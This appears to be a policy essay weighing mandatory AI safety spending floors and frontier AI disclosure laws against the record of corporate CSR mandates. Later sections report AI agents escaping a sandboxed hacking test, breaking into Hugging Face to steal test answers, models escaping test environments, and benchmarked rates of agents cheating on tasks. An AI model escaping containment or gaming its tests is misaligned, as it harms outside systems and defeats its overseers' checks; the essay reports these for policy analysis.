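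The European Union's 2014 directive required about 6,000 large companies to report on social and environmental matters, starting with the 2017 financial year. *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann, 2022) matched covered companies with similar American ones. The European companies increased their CSR activities, starting before they had to publish anything. As with spending in India, the increase was larger at companies that had previously done or reported less. The study relies on data and scores from outside agencies, so part of the increase may reflect better paperwork rather than more activity, as with the Indian ratings.

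Investors expected some of these rules to be costly. *Beyond disclosure* cites research that European companies' share prices fell by 0.79% on news of the directive, and that when British companies first had to publish their carbon emissions, investors reacted worse to larger emitters. These reactions suggest investors thought the disclosures would have consequences. One study of four countries found that mandatory disclosure was associated with higher company valuations, so these rules may not always cost shareholders money.

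### What the effective rules have in common

A disclosure rule seems most likely to change conduct when it covers a harm people can count, produces figures they can compare between firms, and gets those figures to someone who can punish a bad result. Few rules meet all three conditions.

| Rule | Countable harm? | Comparable figures? | Who could punish? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mine-safety records | Injuries and citations | Yes | Investors, regulators | Injuries fell 13% |
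| OSHA press releases | Safety violations | Yes | Workers | 73% fewer violations nearby |
| China's CSR reports | Pollution | Mostly not | The government | Emissions fell in the most affected cities |
| EU's 2014 directive | Some | Mostly not | Investors, customers | CSR activities rose |
| UK modern slavery statements | Hard to count | No | Almost nobody | Many firms ignored the rule |
| India's CSR filings | No, they cover spending | Partly | Almost nobody | Spending rose, but explanations stayed thin |

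Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 has none of the three. Companies with a turnover of at least £36 million must publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains. Forced labor is often hidden several suppliers away, and each company writes the statement in its own words. A company can comply by saying it has done nothing. The government can ask a court to order a company to publish, but it never did so in the law's first years. In 2019 an independent review commissioned by the government estimated that 40% of covered companies were not complying at all.

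The British rule meets none of the conditions, so it can't show which one matters most. India's CSR filings are more useful for that because they report spending in rupees, which readers can compare with the 2% duty. That duty probably caused much of the rise in spending, since a published total means more when the law sets a target for it. But villagers let down by a failed project have little power over the company, and companies' explanations for unspent money stayed weak.

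Comparable figures look less essential. Chinese CSR reports were mostly descriptive, but the government could measure pollution itself and had many ways to punish a factory. Companies did more CSR under the European directive even though it let them choose their reporting format. Without comparable figures, though, outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company has improved or only written a better report. The European Commission reached a similar conclusion about the directive and replaced it in 2022 with much more detailed standards.

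In the two strongest American results, government inspectors found the violations, so a company could not improve its record just by describing itself more favorably. The British statements and Indian CSR reports depend on the company's own account. India's emissions reports fall in between, because only the largest companies must have their figures checked.

None of the rules in the table shows how well a mandate works for a harm that has not happened yet. Mine injuries happen every year, so investors and workers soon learn which companies are careless. They have much less evidence about rare disasters, and a careless company can have a clean record for years through luck.

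### Europe cuts back its reporting rules

The European Union has since exempted most of the companies it had planned to cover. Its 2022 law, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, would have extended reporting to about 50,000 companies, with detailed common standards and outside checks. In February 2025 the Commission proposed removing about 80% of them. In December 2025 the Parliament and member states agreed on a final version that goes further, covering only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover.

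Regulators are also cutting more than half of the compulsory data points for the remaining companies, and the EU has dropped its plan to replace light outside checks with stricter ones.

The Commission mainly wanted to make European companies more competitive with American and Chinese ones. It estimated that this package and a related one would save businesses about €6.3 billion a year in administrative costs. It was also concerned about smaller firms, which didn't have to report but received long questionnaires from large customers that did.

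These concerns are reasonable, particularly about small suppliers, but they are about cost. The first reports under the 2022 law came out in early 2025, just as the Commission proposed the cuts, so nobody could yet know whether the more detailed reports improved companies' conduct. Investors and journalists watch the companies still required to report most closely, so the EU may keep much of the benefit. But it will lose the figures from thousands of mid-sized companies that had reported little before, and Fiechter and colleagues found the largest improvements among such companies.

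## Would a mandatory AI safety budget buy more safety?

AI companies would almost certainly report more safety spending under a mandate, but they might not do much more safety work. Real spending could even fall if the most generous labs cut back toward the legal minimum while others reached it by relabeling existing work. No AI law in force appears to require companies to devote a set share of spending to safety, so forecasts have to rely on voluntary promises, a few company figures and the record of other mandates.

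### Proposals for a safety share

In the best-known proposal, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (October 2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the paper in May 2024. Its authors included three Turing Award winners and a Nobel laureate, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers*.

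Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to require outside audits, require evidence of safety before risky steps, and hold companies legally liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. They did not ask governments to enforce the one-third share by law.

The most detailed proposal for a mandatory safety share came in August 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring each frontier company to use a minimum share of its computing power for published safety research, or to donate that share to outside safety nonprofits. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little damage if companies used all of it to make their models more powerful, and could later rise to about 25%. In the same month, the think tank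 IFP proposed incentives for companies to move resources into safety once automated AI research passes a set level of risk.

Congress has mostly pursued other approaches. PolicyRisk summarizes the main House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as duties to register, publish a safety framework, undergo yearly audits and report incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes similar duties in an earlier draft by some of the same lawmakers. Neither summary mentions a required share of spending for safety. The earlier draft would have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, but that is public money for an oversight office.

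Senator Bernie Sanders's Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would charge AI companies an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity". Its stated aim is to share AI's wealth with the public, so it is a precedent for collecting a levy but not for spending one on safety research.

### What AI companies spend now

The clearest public figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The company had proposed this kind of figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it also said it planned to let outside evaluators verify its numbers.

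The 6% figure is thin evidence because it covers one week at one company. It also leaves out staff and other costs. Safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, as Anthropic pointed out in remarks reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). A team that reads records of how a model behaved may use few chips and still do valuable work. The 6% may therefore understate Anthropic's total effort, and nobody outside the company can say by how much.

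Securities filings have not settled how much AI companies spend on safety. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of who should pay for safety, uses the filing to estimate how Anthropic divides its compute spending. Paying customers accounted for at most 38% of that spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, which includes some safety work, went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Gan took his safety figure from Anthropic's one-week estimate instead, which suggests that the filing has no comparable number.

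If all of the remaining 73% went to research, 6% of it would be about 4.4% of Anthropic's total compute, close to the 5% the AI Futures Project would start with. But the project would count only published research, and Anthropic does not publish all of its safety staff's work.

Figures for other labs are even less informative. Gan cites outside estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its 2024 compute spending into research and development, but those estimates don't separate out safety. Bengio and colleagues estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety, but that figure counts papers, mostly from universities, so it is a poor guide to company budgets.

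A law requiring AI safety spending would start without a baseline, as India's CSR law did, so nobody could easily tell new spending from newly reported spending. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by making AI companies report their safety spending under a common definition for two or three years before any minimum applied.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

The closest thing to a real test is a pledge OpenAI made in July 2023. It set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

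Less than a year later, the company disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at only 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

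The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, said publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Nobody had defined the promise well enough to enforce it. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the final year. The promise also covered only compute "secured to date", so the amount was fixed as of July 2023 while OpenAI's supply kept growing. As an invented example, if OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled its supply each year, it would have 1,500 units over four years. Twenty units in total would be 1.3% of that, and 20 units every year would be 5.3%. OpenAI could therefore have kept the promise while giving safety a small share of its compute.

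OpenAI also disputed who was to receive the 20%, telling US senators in a 2024 letter that it had committed this share to AI safety rather than to one team. By then its leaders had described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. On a broad definition of safety, all of that testing could count toward the 20%.

A law could fix most of these faults by defining the base, the period and the kinds of work that count. A legal minimum would also have given the team's researchers a claim to compute that did not depend on one person's influence. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win it compute, and he stopped working with the team after the failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023.

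### What counts as safety work?

Suppose a lab finds that its coding assistant sometimes deletes files the user told it to leave alone. Fixing this makes the assistant safer, and customers will also pay more for an assistant they can trust. The lab would do this work without any law, and it could honestly record the cost as safety spending.

Much of the work on Bengio and colleagues' list also improves a product. Examples include making models honest, making them behave predictably in new situations, and reducing bias. Other items have less commercial value. Few customers would pay for research into whether a future model might behave well only while people are testing it.

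The AI Futures Project expects that regulators will find it very hard to separate safety research from research that makes models more powerful. The company knows far more than the regulator does, and most projects will probably mix the two.

If a mandate excluded normal business spending, as India's does, a lab could count little except grants to universities and nonprofits. Those grants are useful but would not fix a dangerous fault in the lab's next model. Without the exclusion, a lab could count ordinary business projects toward the mandate, as Brazil's electricity companies did with their cooling tower and call center.

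A narrower list of eligible work would help a little. For example, lawmakers could count tests for dangerous capabilities and leave out general reliability. But the field changes every few months, so a narrow list would soon be out of date, and it would push money toward the listed topics even after researchers had found better ones.

The AI Futures Project suggests making companies publish their safety work. A lab that used its safety compute to build a better product would then pay the whole cost and hand the result to its competitors. The regulator would mainly have to check that the company published its code and results, which is easier than judging what each project was for.

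Labs would keep their best code and methods out of any research they had to publish, so they might learn less from it about the models they sell. The AI Futures Project would therefore let researchers ask outside auditors for permission to withhold some details.

Companies would probably ask for a lot of secrecy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. The assessment covered how far AI speeds up research, a more sensitive subject than most safety work, but it still suggests that auditors would need to see far more than the public does, and that readers would have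 to trust the auditors.

### Would the spending be real?

Reported spending would easily pass the first of the five tests. Every covered lab would search its accounts for work that qualifies, and the total would jump in the first year even if no researcher switched to different work.

Whether the money is really spent is less of a worry than in India, since a lab would spend most of it in-house. But a lab could overstate how much it spends on safety. If an hour on a chip costs a lab $1 and it rents that hour to customers for $3, it could charge the safety budget $3 and report $300 million of safety compute that cost it $100 million. It could also give safety teams its oldest chips and count them at the price of new ones. A rule requiring labs to report compute at cost could prevent both.

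Compute is at least easy to count. Gan cites research showing that outsiders can detect and measure it, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. But outsiders can't tell from the chips whether an experiment is meant to make models safer or more powerful, so counting compute does not settle what qualifies as safety work.

### Two labs and a 10% floor

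Whether a mandate increases total safety spending depends on what the most generous labs do. Suppose two labs each spend $10 billion a year on research. The careful lab spends 15% of that on safety, or $1.5 billion, and its rival spends 4%, or $0.4 billion. Together they spend $1.9 billion on safety.

A new law then sets a floor of 10%, and both labs move to it. The rival adds $0.6 billion and the careful lab cuts $0.5 billion, so the reported total rises to $2.0 billion. But if $0.3 billion of that is relabeled product work, real safety spending has fallen to $1.7 billion, about 11% less than before the law, even though the regulator would see full compliance and a higher total.

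With the same relabeling, the floor raises real spending only if the careful lab stays above 12%. If the lab cut back as Indian companies did, it would fall below that level. The ten generous firms in Dharmapala and Khanna's study cut about 70% of their spending above 2% in the law's first year. A similar cut would take the lab to about 11.4% and real spending to $1.84 billion. Rajgopal and Tantri estimate an overall cut of about 30%, which would take the lab to 10.5% and real spending to $1.75 billion.

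These examples are only illustrative, because charity and safety budgets serve different purposes. India's mandate weakened firms' desire to stand out through charitable spending, but AI labs also do safety work to avoid embarrassing failures and lawsuits, and they would still have those reasons whatever their rivals were required to do.

Competition, however, pushes companies to spend less on safety. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say the race for dominance may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. A finance chief who wants more chips for the next model would find it easier to argue for spending only 10% on safety once the government had called that enough.

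Low spenders in India far outnumbered generous firms, so their increases outweighed the generous firms' cuts. Only a few companies build frontier AI models, so a cut at one could cancel the gains at another.

The result depends on how high lawmakers set the floor. At a third, each lab would owe $3.33 billion, and neither would have spending above the floor to cut. Together they would have to relabel almost $4.8 billion of other spending as safety before real safety spending fell below its starting point. But the rival would have to expand its safety work more than eightfold, and relabeling engineers as safety staff is much quicker than hiring researchers. A 5% floor would be easy to meet, but it would raise the rival's spending by only $0.1 billion and let the careful lab cut $1 billion.

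### Would more research make AI safer?

Nobody has measured how much danger an extra dollar of safety research removes. AI safety has no equivalent of India's school census, and a lab can count its papers and tests but not the accidents they prevent. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical work may not solve the hardest problems in time, but argue that more of it should help because researchers have done so little.

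Gan's model shows what one would have to assume. In it, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the chance of losing control of AI. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab learns some things simply by watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that safety receives. If that share is s and the starting share is 5%, the speed of learning relative to the start is:

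½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

Doubling the share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Raising the share to 14.8% speeds up learning by about 36%, which cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58% in Gan's main scenario.

The drop is large because of the model's inputs. Gan takes the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, together with a judgment about how much a year's pause would help, and sets the productivity of safety research to match. He describes his results as a conditional scenario, not estimates. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. Gan compared rules under 13 versions of how safety research might work and found that not knowing how productive the research is led to small losses. Not knowing whether safety work also makes models more powerful led to much larger losses, and that same uncertainty makes relabeling easy.

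Safety researchers may also be scarcer than money. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members when it closed, despite the importance OpenAI had placed on it. If every lab had to triple its safety budget in a year, much of the money would go to higher salaries for the same few researchers, or to compute-heavy experiments that answer minor questions.

The last of the five tests is whether the firm's own conduct changes. A safety budget has an advantage over Indian CSR because the work is about the company's own product. A team that finds a dangerous fault can tell the people who build the model. But a spending rule does not make the lab act on the warning, and a lab could spend the required 10% and release the model anyway. When Leike left OpenAI, he complained about compute and also said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) later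 listed eight more researchers who had left.

### The case for a floor

India's experience still gives some reason to want a mandatory AI safety budget. Many firms went from spending nothing to spending something, and reported spending on schools seems to have done some good on average. If a minimum for AI safety spending worked as well, it would fund a good deal of useful research along with waste.

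A mandate's largest benefit might come from raising safety spending at the least careful lab. In the two-lab example, the rival's real safety spending would rise from $0.4 billion to $0.7 billion even if it did all the relabeling. This gain could matter more than the careful lab's cut if catastrophe is most likely to start at the least careful lab.

Diminishing returns support the same conclusion. If each lab's learning grows with the square root of its spending, as Gan assumes for the half that needs compute, the two labs together lose only about 1% of their learning when real spending drops by 11%, because the rival learns more from its first dollars than the careful lab did from its last. This assumes that each lab does most of its own learning. If labs share their findings, total spending matters more, and the cut at the careful lab does more harm.

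A minimum that binds every lab also removes one reason to hold back on safety spending. Without it, a lab that moves compute from its next model to safety may fall behind a rival that does not. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. Mowshowitz also thinks that the filing plays down how much Anthropic would pay for safety. Investors may accept the cost of safety more readily when every competitor bears it, although a national law would not bind competitors abroad.

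### Other ways to write the rule

A simple floor lets careful labs cut their safety spending. The table shows how some alternatives would affect the same two labs. Each levy row assumes that the fund spends all its money on safety research.

| Rule | What the two labs do | Real safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | They spend 15% and 4% | $1.9 billion |
| 10% floor | Both move to 10% and relabel $0.3 billion | $1.7 billion |
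| Rule against cuts | Neither changes | $1.9 billion |
| 10% floor with a rule against cuts | They report 15% and 10% and relabel $0.3 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 2% levy for independent research | Both cut their own safety work by the amount they pay | $1.9 billion |
| 2% levy for independent research | Neither cuts its own safety work | $2.3 billion |

On its own, a rule against cuts does nothing about the rival, but it fixes the main fault of a floor. However, a lab that can never reduce its safety share will hesitate to raise it, and a lab that expects the law has a reason to report a low starting figure. Lawmakers could soften these effects by letting labs cut slowly, or by basing the limit on a three-year average, as India does with profits.

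Under a levy, the company doesn't decide what counts as safety spending, so a lab can't reduce what it owes by relabeling product work. Independent researchers also have less reason to hide unwelcome results. Even if both labs cut their own safety work by the whole amount of the levy, total spending would stay at $1.9 billion. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ends a 2025 paper on AI risk by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

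The levy's success would depend on who ran the fund. By Khanna's account, doubts about officials helped steer India away from a tax, and Brazil's government spent very little of its share on electricity research. The law would need to stop the government from using an AI safety fund to balance its budget. The fund's researchers would also need access to frontier models, which the labs control, so the law would have to require labs to provide access as well as money.

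Some proposals set quotas for compute or staff instead of dollars. Compute is easier to audit than a budget, and a percentage of current compute would have avoided the confusion over OpenAI's fixed pledge. But if safety research needs less compute than training does, a high quota would favor the projects that use the most compute over the best ones. OpenAI's Superalignment team had researchers but lacked compute, so the company could have met a staff quota while the team's more ambitious ideas stalled. A staff quota would also be the easiest to evade, because companies can change job titles.

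A lab can meet a compute quota by serving fewer customers or by slowing the research that makes its models more powerful. Gan finds that the better choice for the lab depends on how it divides its compute now, because a lab that already puts most of it into research loses little time by giving up one more percentage point. On his main assumptions, the lab gives up less by cutting capability research when that research takes more than 64% of its compute. Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggest that its share may be above that level, although the 73% in those accounts also covers free users and internal use.

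Spending early also works better in Gan's model, because knowledge that a lab gains early protects it for longer. The best rule he found that takes compute only from customers starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and falls to 5% about halfway to the most powerful models. The AI Futures Project would instead start at 5% and rise to 25%, because nobody yet knows how to enforce the rule. Both arguments are sound, and together they are a reason to test enforcement soon, while mistakes would do little harm.

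The approach furthest from a spending mandate is to require results and let companies decide what to spend. Bengio and colleagues want developers to make safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within acceptable limits. They also want companies to commit in advance to specific measures they will take if a model shows specific dangerous abilities. In September 2026 senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

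If the rules require safety results instead of spending, a lab gains nothing by relabeling other work as safety, because the regulator doesn't check how much it spent. A lab that finds a cheaper way to make its model safe can keep the savings, whereas a spending floor would make it spend the money on something else. A results rule can also govern a lab's conduct directly. If a lab catches a model trying to deceive its developers, it can satisfy a spending rule by funding another research project, but a results rule can require it to withdraw the model.

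Results are hard to measure. The AI Futures Project's preferred rule would cap the risk that each company creates, perhaps at an average of 1% a month for a catastrophe as bad as losing control of AI. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk. Aviation regulators can set such limits because aircraft fly millions of hours and engineers can test the parts. AI assessors would be estimating the chance of something that has never happened, while the companies pressed them for a low number. The project admits that a poor version of the rule could crowd out cruder rules that are harder to game.

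It also concedes that a cap on near-term risk may not encourage long-term research. A company that must show its current model is safe has little reason to study problems that might appear in five years, especially if its rivals would benefit equally from the answers. A spending rule makes more sense for that work. Lawmakers could require safety results for the models that companies build and use now, and fund long-term research through a levy.

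## Would mandatory AI disclosures change what companies do?

Mandatory AI disclosures in their present form would probably change what companies do, but only slightly. California's law has been in force for eleven months, too short for good evidence, and 2026's best-known AI safety incident apparently fell outside it. A similar law for hiring software had little visible effect in New York City, where employers decided for themselves whether it covered them. The new AI laws let outsiders hold a company to its published promises, but the company writes those promises.

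### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its full duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes what these companies must do.

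Each company must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risks", meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months, and report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Both kinds of report stay confidential.

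The law sets no standard for the framework, so a company only has to explain its own approach. It can also black out trade secrets and security details, as long as it justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

| Law | Applies from | What the public sees | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Attorney general, with no routine inspection | $1 million per violation |
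| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as in California | A new state office | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Safety framework | Outside auditors from 2028, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Summary of training content | The EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

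New York first passed a much stricter bill that would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to TechRepublic's *New York's RAISE Act* (2025). The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, follows California's law closely and has much lower fines, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. It still requires incident reports within 72 hours, and the state's new office can write further rules, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

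The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026*. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order fixes and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

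So far the Commission prefers persuasion. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) presents private "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice, followed by fines or the withdrawal of a model if these fail. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that the enforcement team has 36 people. The team is small, but it oversees far fewer companies than most regulators do.

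The American fines are too small to worry a large company. California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, and 0.002% for one that makes $50 billion. The EU could fine the larger company $1.5 billion. India's CSR penalties are capped, so they have the same problem as the American fines.

### What lawmakers took out of SB 53

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required audits, created a dedicated regulatory board and banned some releases, according to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026). Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, followed a year later with the narrower SB 53.

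An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Lawmakers dropped them to meet opponents' objections, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that hurt someone. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the late changes for weakening the safeguards. The protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who notices a problem while working on something else may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

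Without audits, the state depends on journalists, insiders and its own suspicions to learn that a company has broken its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes this criticism and adds that a company could publish a framework admitting it does almost nothing. A company can also abandon a commitment by publishing a new version with a justification. The Stanford analysis concludes that the law gives the public "disclosure of intentions" without verifying that companies comply.

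### Hiring software in New York City

New York City has required outside audits of algorithms for longer than any state has regulated frontier AI. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with automated tools to commission a yearly bias audit and post a summary online. The summary compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

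In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these summaries on the websites of 391 employers. The students found audits for 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and the required notices to candidates for 13.

The other employers may not have been breaking the law. It covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt or is ignoring the law. An employer with an embarrassing audit can also stop using the tool, or decide that the law never covered it.

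The city did little to check for breaches. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one possible breach. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the agency.

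Frontier AI companies are less able to escape notice, since there are only a few of them and they are well known. But they decide, at least at first, whether an incident is serious enough to report.

### What labs publish voluntarily

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. The average was 37 for ten companies in October 2023 and 58 for fourteen in May 2024. By December 2025 it had fallen to 40 for thirteen companies, with scores ranging from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney.

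Part of the fall comes from the scoring, because the researchers changed which companies they scored and made the questions harder between editions. Much of the 2024 rise also came from the index itself, which prompted companies to give the researchers information they had never published. Still, the scores suggest that voluntary openness can fade once attention moves on, which is an argument for making it compulsory.

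Some AI companies have also weakened their promises about conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates nine leading AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

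Competition probably explains most of this. But a law that makes companies keep their promises also gives them a reason to promise less, and SB 53 sets no minimum for those promises. A minimum could let the law hold companies to their promises without rewarding the ones that promised least.

### The first alleged violation

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports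 that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and had no definitive test for that ability.

The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The dispute shows how the law can work. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its report on the model and accuse the company of breaking state law. Nobody had that recourse when OpenAI fell short of its 20% computing pledge. The dispute also shows the law's weakness, because the framework's ambiguity helped OpenAI, which had written it. That gives companies good reason to word their next frameworks vaguely.

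### The breach that nobody had to report

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from its own models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with safety filters off, in an isolated computing environment. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. KQED reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, and that Hugging Face stopped it itself before OpenAI had traced it to its own test.

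California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the state had grounds for that view. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

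The models may have deceived OpenAI, which was not testing whether they would attack a real company. But they hurt nobody and did little financial damage, so it is hard to argue that the breach showed a much higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often need the details a report is supposed to supply to judge whether an incident meets these conditions. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

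The state would not have learned much from a report anyway, because a report needs to include only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved a model being used internally. The public would not have seen it, since these reports are exempt from California's public records law.

The consequences came from outside SB 53. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Reuters, *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Publicity probably did more to change OpenAI's conduct in those weeks than the new law did.

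That publicity began because Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it. If the models had broken into a company that didn't notice, or preferred to keep quiet, the public might have learned nothing. KQED notes that in July only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment, but other labs may have had such failures without disclosing them.

### Could anyone compare the labs?

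Disclosure rules in other industries worked best when they covered a harm people could count, gave comparable figures and reached someone who could punish a bad result. SB 53 does poorly on the first two. It mainly concerns catastrophes that have not happened, and each company chooses its own tests and danger levels, so readers can't rank the labs from their reports.

Near misses would be easier to count than catastrophes. A law could require every lab to publish how often its models got past security controls or entered systems they had no permission to use. There are already incidents to count. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped their test environments.

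Such a count could penalize the labs that monitor most closely. Suppose a hypothetical lab monitors every test run and finds all ten of its escapes. Its rival has 20 escapes but monitors only a tenth of its runs and finds two. The published figures would make the rival look five times safer, even though it had twice as many escapes. American mine-safety records avoided this problem because government inspectors wrote the citations. For AI, either outsiders would have to do the checking or the law would have to require every lab to monitor all of its runs.

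Gray Swan, a security startup, has shown that outsiders can produce comparable figures without a disclosure law. In early December 2026 it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

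Two Google models differ by almost 55 points, which no reader could learn from a company-wide safety framework. The behavior also matters, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Businesses choosing a coding agent can respond to these figures by buying a different one.

A law could help with two of the tracker's limits. Gray Swan can test only models it has access to, and one of the models in the July breach was unreleased. Companies may also get their models to do well on these 25 scenarios without reducing cheating elsewhere. A law could give independent testers access to unreleased models and have them change the tests regularly.

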